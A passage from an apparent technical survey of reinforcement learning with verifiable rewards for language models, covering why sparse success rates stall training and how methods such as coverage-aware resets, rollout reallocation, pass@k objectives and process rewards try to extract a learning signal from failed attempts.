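With γ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 20,000 checks when α is one in a hundred and about 100 million when α is one in a million. The number of checks grows in proportion to 1/α, so training with a low success rate is still possible but takes many more checks.

The picture changes where the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random. There α is about k^(−N), and the formula calls for around k^N checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no cleverer algorithm avoids this in the worst case. For every learner that can sample from the base model and query the reward, there is a task with the stated margin on which it needs about as many checks as the formula gives. Better pre-training methods do not escape either. In this model a base model trained on n solved examples reaches an error of about 1/(γ²n), and in the worst case any method that uses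 the same n examples leaves it at chance level on the prompts beyond that. To go much below that error, a developer must supply more solved examples or pay the exponential price. (A reward after every token would lower the worst case from about k^N checks to about N · k, but it requires a checker that can judge unfinished solutions.)

A synthetic task with 32 types of prompt illustrates the barrier. Answers are 128 tokens long with a vocabulary of 32, so the number of possible answers, k^N, is about 10^193. On four of the types, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below 10^(−12), so the run had practically no chance of sampling a success on them. After 4,000 steps of training on outcome rewards, with 1,024 rollouts each, those four types were still at zero, while many of the others had improved. Progress on the other types did not carry over through the shared weights, but the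 task made such transfer unlikely from the start because the input vectors of different types were nearly at right angles to one another.

Their evidence from real models is weaker. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, the version with further training for reasoning. The trained model did better across most of the difficulty range, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. They take this to mean that the further training could not enable the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it. But 64 failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so the trained model could have improved a great deal on the hardest problems and still failed every attempt.

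Several of the assumptions make the barrier look higher than it is in practice. A real maths problem has many correct solutions, differing in wording and method, rather than a single correct sequence out of k^N, and p is the sum of all their probabilities. The features of a real network also change during training. Most importantly, the result describes the worst case, a task where solving some prompts teaches the model nothing about the rest. The 1/α part of the theory seems a safer guide, because it follows from the fact that a model learning only from successes cannot learn until one occurs.

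A cleverer search might seem to offer a way out. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine this by counting two costs separately: how many responses the algorithm submits for a reward, and how many it must sample from the model. Their measure of coverage compares the base model with the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, and takes the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two give to any response. For a 0-or-1 reward, the ratio for a correct response is

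1 / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−1/β)).

With a weak penalty, this is close to 1/p, so the hardest prompt determines the measure. With a strong penalty, it cannot exceed e^(1/β), because the best policy must stay near the base model.

An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses can keep the number of reward checks independent of coverage, but poor coverage still increases the number of responses it has to sample. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm in their framework can guarantee success without sampling about as many responses as the smaller of the coverage measure and e^(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. They also give an algorithm that samples a number of responses polynomial in the coverage measure.

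This result also assumes policies with a linear final layer. Its practical value depends on whether checking attempts or generating them takes more resources. If human experts or a slow proof checker supply the rewards, reducing the number of checks helps a great deal. In the usual maths setting, generating the rollouts takes nearly all the compute and comparing a boxed answer with the right one takes almost none, so clever exploration that reduces the number of checks would save little.

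### How coverage can collapse during training

The base model's coverage describes only the start of a run, because after the first update the rollouts come from a changed policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the new policy's coverage can become far worse than the base model's even while the average reward rises at every step. They call this *coverage collapse*.

A prompt with three possible responses shows how it happens:

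| Response | Reward | Probability before | Advantage | Change in weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | +0.27 | +0.027 | 9.7% |
| Nearly as good | 0.9 | 70% | +0.17 | +0.119 | 74.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | −0.73 | −0.146 | 16.2% |

Each response has its own weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. The exact policy gradient for a weight is the response's probability times its advantage. The best response has the largest advantage, but because the policy seldom produces it, its weight grows much less than the second-best response's. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the best response becomes less likely.

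Huang and colleagues construct a case with a single prompt in which this continues until little signal remains. The base model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, but REINFORCE drives that probability down until C is exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. The number of steps needed to recover is then exponential too. (Reducing ε from 1/100 to 1/10,000 raises 1/√ε from 10 to 100.) The calculation uses exact gradients and a separate weight for every response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts causes the decline. Best-of-N sampling from the base model would find the best response in a few tries.

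This construction depends on graded rewards, because with a 0-or-1 reward and one prompt, the average reward is p itself and cannot rise while p falls. With several prompts and shared weights, however, coverage can worsen even under a 0-or-1 reward. If training moves one problem from p = 0.5 to 0.9 and another from 0.1 to 0.01, the average success rate rises from 30% to about 46%, while C rises from 6 to about 51. The theorem does not cover this case, but Qu and colleagues saw similar interference when they trained on easy and hard problems together.

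Huang and colleagues show that, in their construction, a KL penalty towards the base model fails as a safeguard at any strength. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy near the base model also stops it from improving, and one weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy starts to constrain the policy only after coverage has collapsed.

Their remedy is to reset the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. Each round can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. If a round reaches its optimum exactly, the new policy is

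π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · e^(η r(x, y)),

where η is larger for a weaker penalty. For a 0-or-1 reward, every round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^η. With η = 1, a problem that starts at p = 0.001 reaches p = 0.5 in about seven rounds.

Each of the seven rounds must get close to its optimum, which requires sampling successes. In the full guarantee for a version of PPO with resets and without clipping, the number of samples is still proportional to the base model's C. Resetting the reference preserves the successes that the base model already produces but doesn't add new ones.

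The guarantee also may not cover the hard problems, where sparse rewards cause trouble. Huang and colleagues prove that throughout training the policy produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did, but only on a share 1 − 1/(2√ln(eT)) of prompts, where T is the number of rounds. For 100 rounds this is 79%, and the remaining 21% could include every hard problem in the set. The proof that training reaches this point efficiently again assumes a linear final layer, along with a reward that is linear in the same features. Their simulation shows the collapse and the fix for it on a small artificial problem. They expect the same effect in real language models but have not measured it there.

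Some developers reset the reference anyway. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's training procedure and *ProRL* (2025), a long reinforcement learning run by Liu, Diao and colleagues, as examples. *ProRL* reset it because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference came to dominate the loss and slowed learning.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable, since it depends so heavily on what the base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this view its best-known support. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher than the base models at small k but lower at large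 k. This suggests that training had concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already find and had lost some of the rarer ones.

*ProRL* reported the opposite, an expansion of the range of solvable problems after prolonged training. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected to the measure. They found that the comparison can change when an answer counts only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. Without that requirement, lucky guesses count as successes. In AIME, an American school competition often used as a benchmark, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%. At large k, a model can therefore look capable because its guesses are varied, and training that removes those guesses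 will look like a loss of ability.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 maths problems, and measured pass@k for k up to 1,024. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had described. But on BoxNet, a task on which the base model did badly, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Other results varied with the training data and the model. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on the programming benchmark CodeContests. On the 2025 AIME problems, the same maths training moved the two models in opposite directions.

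The base model's success rate on BoxNet averaged 3.8% but varied widely between problems. If every problem had a 3.8% success rate, 1,024 attempts at each would solve practically all of them, but the base model solved only 34%. Most of its successes therefore came from a minority of problems, and on most of the others its success rate must have been well below one in a thousand.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a theorem about finite numbers of attempts. In their model, a policy picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that worked on the training prompts, and this preference spreads to other prompts with similar features. To isolate the choice of strategy, they assume that a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer, so a problem's success rate is the probability of picking a valid strategy.

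Let a be a share of the benchmark's problems and N the number of attempts, with N greater than ln(4/a). The theorem gives one condition for a loss of coverage and another for a gain:

- Pass@N falls by more than a/2 if training removes every valid strategy on at least a share a of the problems, and the base model's success rate was at or below ln(4/a)/N on at most a share a/4.
- Pass@N rises by more than a/4 if the base model's success rate was at or below 1/(4N) on at least a share a of the problems, and after training at most a share a/4 remain at or below ln(4/a)/N.

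The proof mostly consists of counting problems above and below two success rates. A problem with success rate 1/(4N) remains unsolved after N attempts at least about three-quarters of the time, while one with a success rate above ln(4/a)/N remains unsolved with probability below a/4. For 1,024 attempts and a = 20%, the two thresholds are about 0.02% and 0.3%. Pass@1024 rises by more than five percentage points if a fifth of the problems start below 0.02% and training leaves no more than a twentieth of all problems below 0.3%. It drops by more than ten points if training eliminates the valid strategies on a fifth of the problems and the base model's success rate was below 0.3% on no more than a twentieth.

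So pass@N at large N mostly reflects problems with a success rate near 1/N, and success rates on these problems can rise or fall while pass@1 improves. This accounts for much of the disagreement, since studies with different benchmarks, base models and training data measure different sets of rare successes. Like the earlier theorems, this one assumes linear policies. It also assumes that the training prompts have unrelated features and that training runs to convergence with a vanishing KL penalty. Its most important restriction is the fixed list of strategies. Under this restriction, pass@N can rise without any new strategy, but the theorem cannot show whether real models ever invent one.

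Cheng and colleagues looked for new strategies by having a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by approach, using 16 responses per question from Qwen before training and 16 after. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the sharpening view. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that none of the 16 base responses to the same question had used. This is weak evidence of invention, just as 32 failures are weak evidence of impossibility, because a small sample can miss rare responses. An approach that the base model takes 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time.

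Taken literally, the claim that training never goes beyond the base model rules out almost nothing, because the base model's success rate p is seldom exactly zero. A more useful question is whether training can make a problem solvable in a few attempts when the base model would need many thousands. The BoxNet results suggest that it sometimes can. Qwen was trained only on mathematics and never received a reward for a BoxNet problem, so its improvement on BoxNet must have come from what it learned on other problems. The worst-case lower bound is constructed so that other problems provide no such help, and how much a real training set provides has to be measured.

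## Sampling more and rewarding exploration

The simplest response to a run of failures is to keep sampling. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p rollouts on average, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p.

| Success rate p | Average wait for a first success | Rollouts for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 |
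| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 |

The whole R1-Zero run generated about 5.3 million rollouts. At 30,000 rollouts per problem, that would cover fewer than 180 problems, once each.

A single success in a very large group also has little effect if the update averages over the whole group. With one success in 30,000 rollouts, the factor p̂(1 − p̂) in Dr. GRPO's update is about 1/30,000. Developers can avoid this by training on a small selection, such as the success and seven of the failures, which raises the factor to about 0.11. They still have to generate the large group to find the success.

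### Larger groups for every prompt

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the group size from 16 to 512 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. After another 174 hours of training, the model's maths score had risen from 61.7 to 63.0 and its programming score from 52.0 to 54.2. A comparison run that kept groups of 16 reached 62.0 and 52.7 after 134 hours. The large-group run had passed both of those scores by hour 98.

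Part of this advantage came from large groups using graphics processors more efficiently, which nearly doubled generation speed, from 36.5 to 72.4 responses per second. Large groups also wasted fewer responses, since 62% of their responses were in groups with both successes and failures, compared with 41% for groups of 16. On a few benchmarks neither run improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may be too few for some harder problems. That is plausible, because when each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a group of 512 contains a success only 5% of the time.

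Larger groups leave less compute for updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. They fixed the total number of rollouts and varied the rollouts per problem (the group size), the problems per step and the number of steps. The best group size grew with the total budget and then levelled off.

It levelled off sooner on hard problems, defined as those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at most once in 16 attempts. On these, groups of 512 gave a lower final average reward than smaller groups. The larger groups helped the model solve more problems at least once in four attempts, but smaller groups, with more updates, made it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The same trade-off appeared on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. Cheng and colleagues explain that very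 large groups use much of the budget on problems that the model still fails to solve.

### Discarding groups without contrast

Many developers save compute by filtering out all-fail and all-correct groups. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this *dynamic sampling*. The software generates 16 rollouts per prompt, discards every group that is all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. *DAPO* reports tests on a 32-billion-parameter model in which changes to the training method were added one at a time. Dynamic sampling was added last and gave the largest gain, raising accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 42% to 50%.

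The filter avoids computing updates that would have been zero, but the model must still generate the discarded rollouts. At p = 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 rollouts is mixed, so getting one group through the filter takes about 1,000 rollouts, the same as the expected wait of 1/p for a single success.

Critics object that the filter discards hard problems. Discarding a group in which every attempt failed loses no reward signal, because the group provided none. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that the harm comes from the next step, when the software fills the empty places with other prompts, mostly of medium difficulty, and gives the failed problem no extra attempts. The batch therefore trains the model mainly on problems that it already solves fairly often.

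Some newer methods drop unpromising prompts even earlier. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) proposes probing each prompt briefly, abandoning those that look all-correct or all-wrong, and using the remaining rollouts on fresh prompts. If the probe were four rollouts long, a problem with p = 5% would look all-wrong 81% of the time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) starts with a few rollouts for every prompt, then gives more, in several rounds, to the prompts whose rewards have varied most. A prompt with no success so far has zero variance, so prompts with mixed results are favoured over it. Both methods can make training more efficient overall, but neither favours the hardest problems.

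### Moving rollouts to harder prompts

Other methods do give hard prompts more attempts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which one fills a container of fixed size with the most valuable items. The container is the total number of rollouts in a step, and the value of giving N rollouts to a prompt is

[1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N] · p(1 − p)².

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second approximates how much one update would raise the success rate and is largest at p = 1/3.

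With the total fixed at 2,048 rollouts for 256 prompts, this rule gave some prompts as many as 93 rollouts instead of the usual eight. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised average benchmark scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points over GRPO. Li and colleagues estimate that dividing rollouts equally among prompts would take about twice the compute to reach the same scores.

However, the formula assigns little value to extra rollouts on the hardest problems. When p is tiny, one more rollout raises the chance of a mixed group by about p, and the second factor is also about p, so the value of the extra rollout is only about p². A rollout at p = 0.001 therefore has about a hundredth of the value of one at p = 0.01. The method also estimates p from the previous pass through the data, so a prompt with no successes in that pass has an estimated value of zero and receives only the rollouts left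 over after the other prompts' allocations.

After 1,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model still failed every attempt at 3,596 of the 17,917 training problems, only 5% fewer than the 3,793 under ordinary GRPO. The model had solved 577 of those 3,596 at least once earlier in training, so for these problems the difficulty was also in retaining a success. Li and colleagues suggest storing such successes and training on them again.

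*Reinforce-Ada* starts from a different objective, the average of log p instead of the average of p. Dividing the policy gradient from earlier by p gives

∇ log p = (1 − p) · (E[s | correct] − E[s | wrong]),

so the small factor p that made the gradient vanish has gone. Estimating this gradient still requires successes, however. Multiplying an ordinary update by one over the measured success rate would achieve nothing for an all-fail group, because the measured rate is 0. Xiong and colleagues therefore sample until they have a set number of successes. Collecting K of them takes K/p rollouts on average, so hard prompts automatically get more attempts in the right proportion.

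The experiments limited sampling to 32 rollouts per prompt. The best version sampled until it had both correct and wrong responses, then trained on four of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.6% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four, 47.3% for GRPO with groups of 16, and 45.9% for dynamic sampling. For three larger models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the gains over GRPO were 1.1 to 1.3 points. Each training step took 2.8 times as long for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long for the 7-billion-parameter one.

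Xiong and colleagues attribute all-fail groups to taking too few samples. This was largely true of their data. On part of the problem collection they used, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of problems on the first attempt and 81.3% within 256 attempts. They had also removed every problem that the base model failed on all 16 attempts. Their gains are therefore good evidence for problems with a success rate of a few per cent, but no evidence about those with much lower rates. With a limit of 32 rollouts, the chance of finding even one success falls below a half once the success rate is under about 2%.

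Two further methods predict which prompts should get more rollouts. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) favours prompts at the edge of what the model can solve, and reports a better balance between pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. The method in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) estimates a prompt's success rate partly from results on similar prompts, so the estimate can be above zero even when no attempt has succeeded. It then allocates rollouts to minimise the variance of the gradient. This rule is unlikely to give many rollouts to prompts with a tiny p, because they add little variance.

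### Entropy bonuses

Exploration incentives are meant to change the policy so that its attempts differ more from one another, whereas sampling more rollouts leaves the policy unchanged. The oldest such incentive is the entropy bonus, which shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

In a long solution, an entropy bonus can easily do more harm than good. For example, a model might give 999 tokens of a correct 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99 each, but give the remaining, crucial token a probability of only 0.001. An entropy bonus might raise the crucial token's probability tenfold, to 0.01. If it also lowered the others from 0.99 to 0.98, their product would shrink by a factor of about 25,000, and the whole solution would become about 2,500 times less likely.

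Qu and colleagues tested an exploration bonus, combined with a KL penalty, on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Throughout the run, the share of problems with no success in eight rollouts stayed close to that of ordinary training. Entropy rose sharply early in the run and stayed high.

In their study of compute budgets, Cheng and colleagues saw similar instability on hard problems, and removing both the bonus and the penalty made training steadier and raised the reward. The first study's five authors all worked on this one too, so the agreement is not fully independent. On easier problems, which the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, using both terms gave the best results. Frequent rewards on these problems quickly make the policy too uniform, and a bonus can slow this down. On hard problems, the bonus can dominate the update because there is little reward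 to counteract it.

### A higher clipping limit

With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, one batch of rollouts can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* argues that this holds back unusual choices, so it raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. A token can then climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 batches instead of about 22. In the series of tests on AIME, the higher limit raised accuracy from 36% to 38% and kept entropy from collapsing.

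If all rollouts fail, no token has a positive advantage, so changing the upper limit does nothing. The change can only help the model learn faster from a success it has already sampled.

When Qu and colleagues trained on the hard problems with a higher limit, the number of solvable problems did not meaningfully increase, and entropy again rose out of control, even though the objective contained no entropy bonus. The runs were also very sensitive to the exact limit.

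They explain that a success on a hard problem contains tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. The update raises the probability of those tokens, but one or a few gradient steps cannot raise it enough to make them likely. The steps only make the model less confident in its usual choice. For example, suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, which is an entropy of 0.11. If a rare success used the second token and the update raises it to 5% at the expense of the first, the entropy more than doubles to 0.25. If the update had instead swapped the original probabilities of the first two tokens, the entropy would still be 0.11.

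The tokens that gain most are often words such as "Wait" or "maybe", which signal a change of direction and are followed by especially uncertain choices. Later rollouts then become more random, and repeated updates amplify the effect. A low clipping limit prevents this by suppressing most of the change. This explanation fits the observed rise in entropy, but Qu and colleagues offer it tentatively. One could test it by taking more gradient steps on each rare success and checking whether entropy then falls.

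### Training for at least one success

Ordinary training rewards each rollout separately, so it favours whatever works most reliably. Training on pass@k instead rewards a set of k rollouts if any of them succeeds, which leaves room for risky approaches. (Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the best of N responses, which for a 0-or-1 reward is the same as pass@N. The next section covers a test of it on a graph-search task.) Differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

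∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

For a single problem, this gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one, but the factor in front changes how much each problem counts. With k = 8, the factor is about 7.9 at p = 0.001 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, so the harder problem's weight increases 127-fold relative to the easier one's. If ∇p is zero, this gradient is zero too.

The same limit appears in the estimate from a finite group. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive a weight for each rollout in a group of n. A correct rollout gets k/n. A wrong one gets k/n times the estimated chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts would include a success, so it earns credit for belonging to a successful set. If every rollout fails, that chance is 0 and all the weights vanish. With one success in a group of eight, the weights are:

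| k | Weight of the correct rollout | Weight of each wrong rollout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Qu and colleagues used these weights as rewards when training on their hard problems. Increasing k consistently lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved within eight attempts. They argue that pass@k training gives wrong responses part of the reward, which reduces the contrast with the rare correct ones.

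The table supports this argument only for k close to the group size. With k = 8 and eight rollouts, one success gives every rollout the same weight, and subtracting the group's average leaves no update. But at k = 2 or 4, the difference is larger than in ordinary training, so there must be another cause at those values. One possible cause is that pass@k training reduces its updates on a problem early. Once p reaches 0.5, the factor for k = 8 has shrunk to 0.06, so training does little to make the model reliable.

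The form of the estimator may matter too. In most of their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a version that subtracts from each set's reward the best result the set would have had without the rollout being scored. With this version, a lone success keeps its full weight at k = 8 and the failures get 0.

Their results are the best evidence for pass@k training. On MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. The same change raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's pass@16 from 56.8% to 61.9% and lowered its pass@1 from 51.2% to 48.6%. An entropy bonus raised pass@16 much less for both models. Reducing k gradually during training can improve both pass@1 and pass@16.

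Walder and Karkhanis also report that pass@k training restarted learning on difficult sets of tasks where ordinary training had stalled. This could be consistent with the failures on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A run can stall because easier problems dominate the updates, even though the model still occasionally solves some of the harder ones. In that case, a 127-fold change in the problems' relative weight could substantially improve learning.

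## Getting a signal out of failed attempts

An outcome reward of 0 does not show where an attempt went wrong. To learn more from a failure, a training method must distinguish good steps from bad ones, or one failure from another. The information needed to do this has to come from the model's own probabilities, further attempts, the known answer or a more capable model. On problems that the model never solves, the choice of source matters more than the details of the algorithm.

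### Scoring individual steps

A *process reward* scores a solution while it is still unfinished. Most process rewards rest on the *value* V of a partial solution, which is the probability that some policy, continuing from there, reaches a correct answer. The advantage of a step is the change in this probability:

A = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

Suppose a model solves the remainder problem 25% of the time from the start. Once it has noted that 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1, its chance rises to 60%, but then it miscalculates 7⁴ and the chance falls to 5%. The first step has an advantage of +0.35 and the second −0.55, although the rollout receives a reward of 0. The step advantages over a complete rollout add up to the final reward minus the value at the start, because the values in between cancel.

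Nobody knows V exactly, so the training software estimates it by sampling a few continuations from each point and averaging their rewards. If the continuations come from the policy itself and all of them fail, every estimate is 0 and every step has an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0, so the reward is no denser than before.

Starting from a promising partial solution does improve the odds, but only within a limit. The success rate p is at least the probability of writing a given partial solution times the value of that partial solution, so

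V(partial solution) ≤ p / π(partial solution).

If the model's chance of solving a problem, p, is one in a million, then a partial solution that it writes once in a hundred attempts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a correct answer. If we sample only a handful of continuations from that partial solution, almost certainly all of them will fail.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested step-level rewards on a synthetic task in which the base model never succeeds. The prompt lists the edges of a star-shaped graph, whose branches all start at a central node, and the model must output the path from the centre to the tip of one particular branch. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of length ten. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would succeed 10% of the time, so the base model's constant failure suggests that it also makes mistakes while following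 a branch.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five rollouts per prompt and compared four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, which uses only the outcome reward.
- VinePPO, which computes step advantages from three continuations of the current policy at each point.
- Progress rewards, which add step advantages to the rollout's ordinary advantage but measure them with a different policy, the *prover*. The standard prover is the base model with four tries, of which the best one counts.
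- Best-of-N fine-tuning, with N = 8.

None of the four methods ever earned a reward on the hard version, and their success rates on held-out graphs stayed at zero. VinePPO and progress rewards also took about five times as long to run, because estimating step values makes each training step that much slower. All four methods learned an easier version with three branches of length three, where the base model starts with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO there, so step advantages can speed up learning once some continuations succeed.

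Best-of-N fine-tuning had a further problem. It suppresses each failed response with a weight of

N(1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N),

where f is the failure rate. As f approaches 1, this weight approaches N − 1, which is 7 here. The method then has the same weakness as −1/+1 rewards on all-fail groups. Prakash and Buvanesh capped the weights at 3, but on graphs with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO learns to solve, the method still failed. With a weak KL penalty, the responses degenerated into repeated characters. A penalty that started strong and weakened over time kept the text stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

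Progress rewards might provide a signal even when the policy never succeeds, because the prover can be a different policy that does. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger provers, built from models that solved the hard graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. The step advantages were now nonzero about 50% and 60% of the time, but the policy learned nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repetition. They suspect that the provers were poorly aligned with the policy. A step that helps a capable prover may not help a policy that cannot carry out the rest of the solution. A strong prover can also recover from a useless step, in which case the policy isn't penalized for taking it.

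Noise may have contributed as well. If a prover has a 70% chance of success both before and after a step, two estimates from three continuations each will still differ about 65% of the time. A high share of nonzero advantages is therefore weak evidence that the advantages contain information.

The experiments used a single synthetic task and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes attempts more alike than they would be at 1. The VinePPO result, however, follows from the arithmetic above and would hold for any model whose continuations all fail. The two stronger provers had learned from easier graphs, and mixing such graphs into the training data was enough to solve the hard task with plain Dr. GRPO.

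### What an accurate process reward must know

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it shows that rewards after every token lower the worst-case number of checks from about k^N to about N · k, where N is the number of tokens and k is the vocabulary size.

The algorithm needs fewer draws because it searches for one token at a time. If the policy's full response is wrong, the algorithm returns to the first position and draws tokens until one earns the reward, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. This is like opening a combination lock that clicks whenever a single dial is right. Half of the draws come from the base model and half are uniformly random, so even a token that the base model would never choose turns up after about 2k draws.

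Suppose the base model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and the response has 128 tokens. The whole response then has a probability of about 1.4 in a million, so finding it with an outcome reward takes about 700,000 attempts on average. With a process reward, each token can be redrawn from the base model until it is correct, which takes about 140 checks in total. The number of tries depends on the least likely correct token under a process reward, and on the product of all the tokens' probabilities under an outcome reward.

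However, the theorem assumes the reward

r(x, y₁ … yᵢ) = 1 if y₁ … yᵢ are the first i tokens of the correct response, and 0 otherwise.

Computing this for every i requires already knowing the correct response. The search recovers that response from the reward one token at a time, then trains the policy on it. A developer with such a reward could write down the solution and run supervised fine-tuning instead.

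In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulation, process rewards raised the success rate on the prompts that outcome rewards had left at zero. The theorem is compatible with the star-graph failures because VinePPO's step values came only from the policy's own failures, while the theorem's reward contains the whole solution. Process rewards for real problems fall between the two. A learned scorer may detect progress on a problem that the policy cannot solve, but it needs knowledge from another source, and the results with stronger provers show that such knowledge does not guarantee useful training.

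### Penalising some failures more than others

Other methods stay with the outcome reward and use the model's own uncertainty to decide how strongly to penalise each failure. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts), which treats mixed groups exactly as GRPO does. In the other groups, it replaces the zero advantages with

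- Aₜ = α Hₜ if every rollout is correct,
- Aₜ = −α (max H − Hₜ) if every rollout is wrong.

Here Hₜ is the entropy of the model's next-token choice at position t, max H is the highest entropy anywhere in the same response, and α is a constant, usually 0.1. In an all-fail group, the tokens the model was most confident about therefore receive the largest penalty. Le and colleagues want to penalize uncertain tokens less because they are often where a solution branches, and the model may need those branches later. The method needs no information beyond the checker's verdict.

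They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 problems from MATH and an 8-billion-parameter model on the harder DAPO-Math-17K. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, RL-ZVP's accuracy was 2.84 points higher than GRPO's for the smaller model and 5.15 points higher for the larger one. They also removed parts of the method, using the smaller model and three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
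|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| Without the all-fail groups | 47.8% |
| Without the all-correct groups | 47.3% |
| Advantages of −1 and +1 for every token | 46.9% |
| GRPO | 46.8% |

The all-fail groups account for about two points. The last comparison with RL-ZVP is harder to interpret because switching to −1 and +1 changes both the overall size of the updates and how they are distributed over tokens. Size clearly matters, since halving α reduced the average to 46.8% and tripling it gave 45.8%. On these benchmarks, Le and colleagues also reported the best score reached during each run, which lets luck affect the results more.

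The formula gives no information about which direction is correct when p is zero. The entropy Hₜ depends only on the text before position t, so it acts as a baseline and averages out. The max H term depends on the whole response, and it systematically makes responses less likely if the model is very uncertain at some point in them. This effect is unrelated to correctness, but it is consistent with the steady fall in entropy that Le and colleagues observed.

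The gains probably came from problems that the model solved rarely, but often enough to learn from. At the start, the 8-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, yet with GRPO alone it reached 83% on a standard set of 500 MATH problems. Many of its early failures must have been on problems it could soon learn to solve.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, also use entropy but arrive at nearly the opposite rule. They observed that failures on problems the model was about to solve showed more uncertainty early in the response than failures on problems that stayed unsolved. For each failed rollout, their method NAPO computes

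d = (average of e^H over the first 20% of tokens) / (average of e^H over all tokens).

It rescales d to run from 0 to 1 within the all-fail group and uses −d as the advantage, so the rollout with the most front-loaded uncertainty gets −1 and the one with the least gets 0. Zhu and colleagues argue that a small update can more easily change the model's output where its uncertainty is still high.

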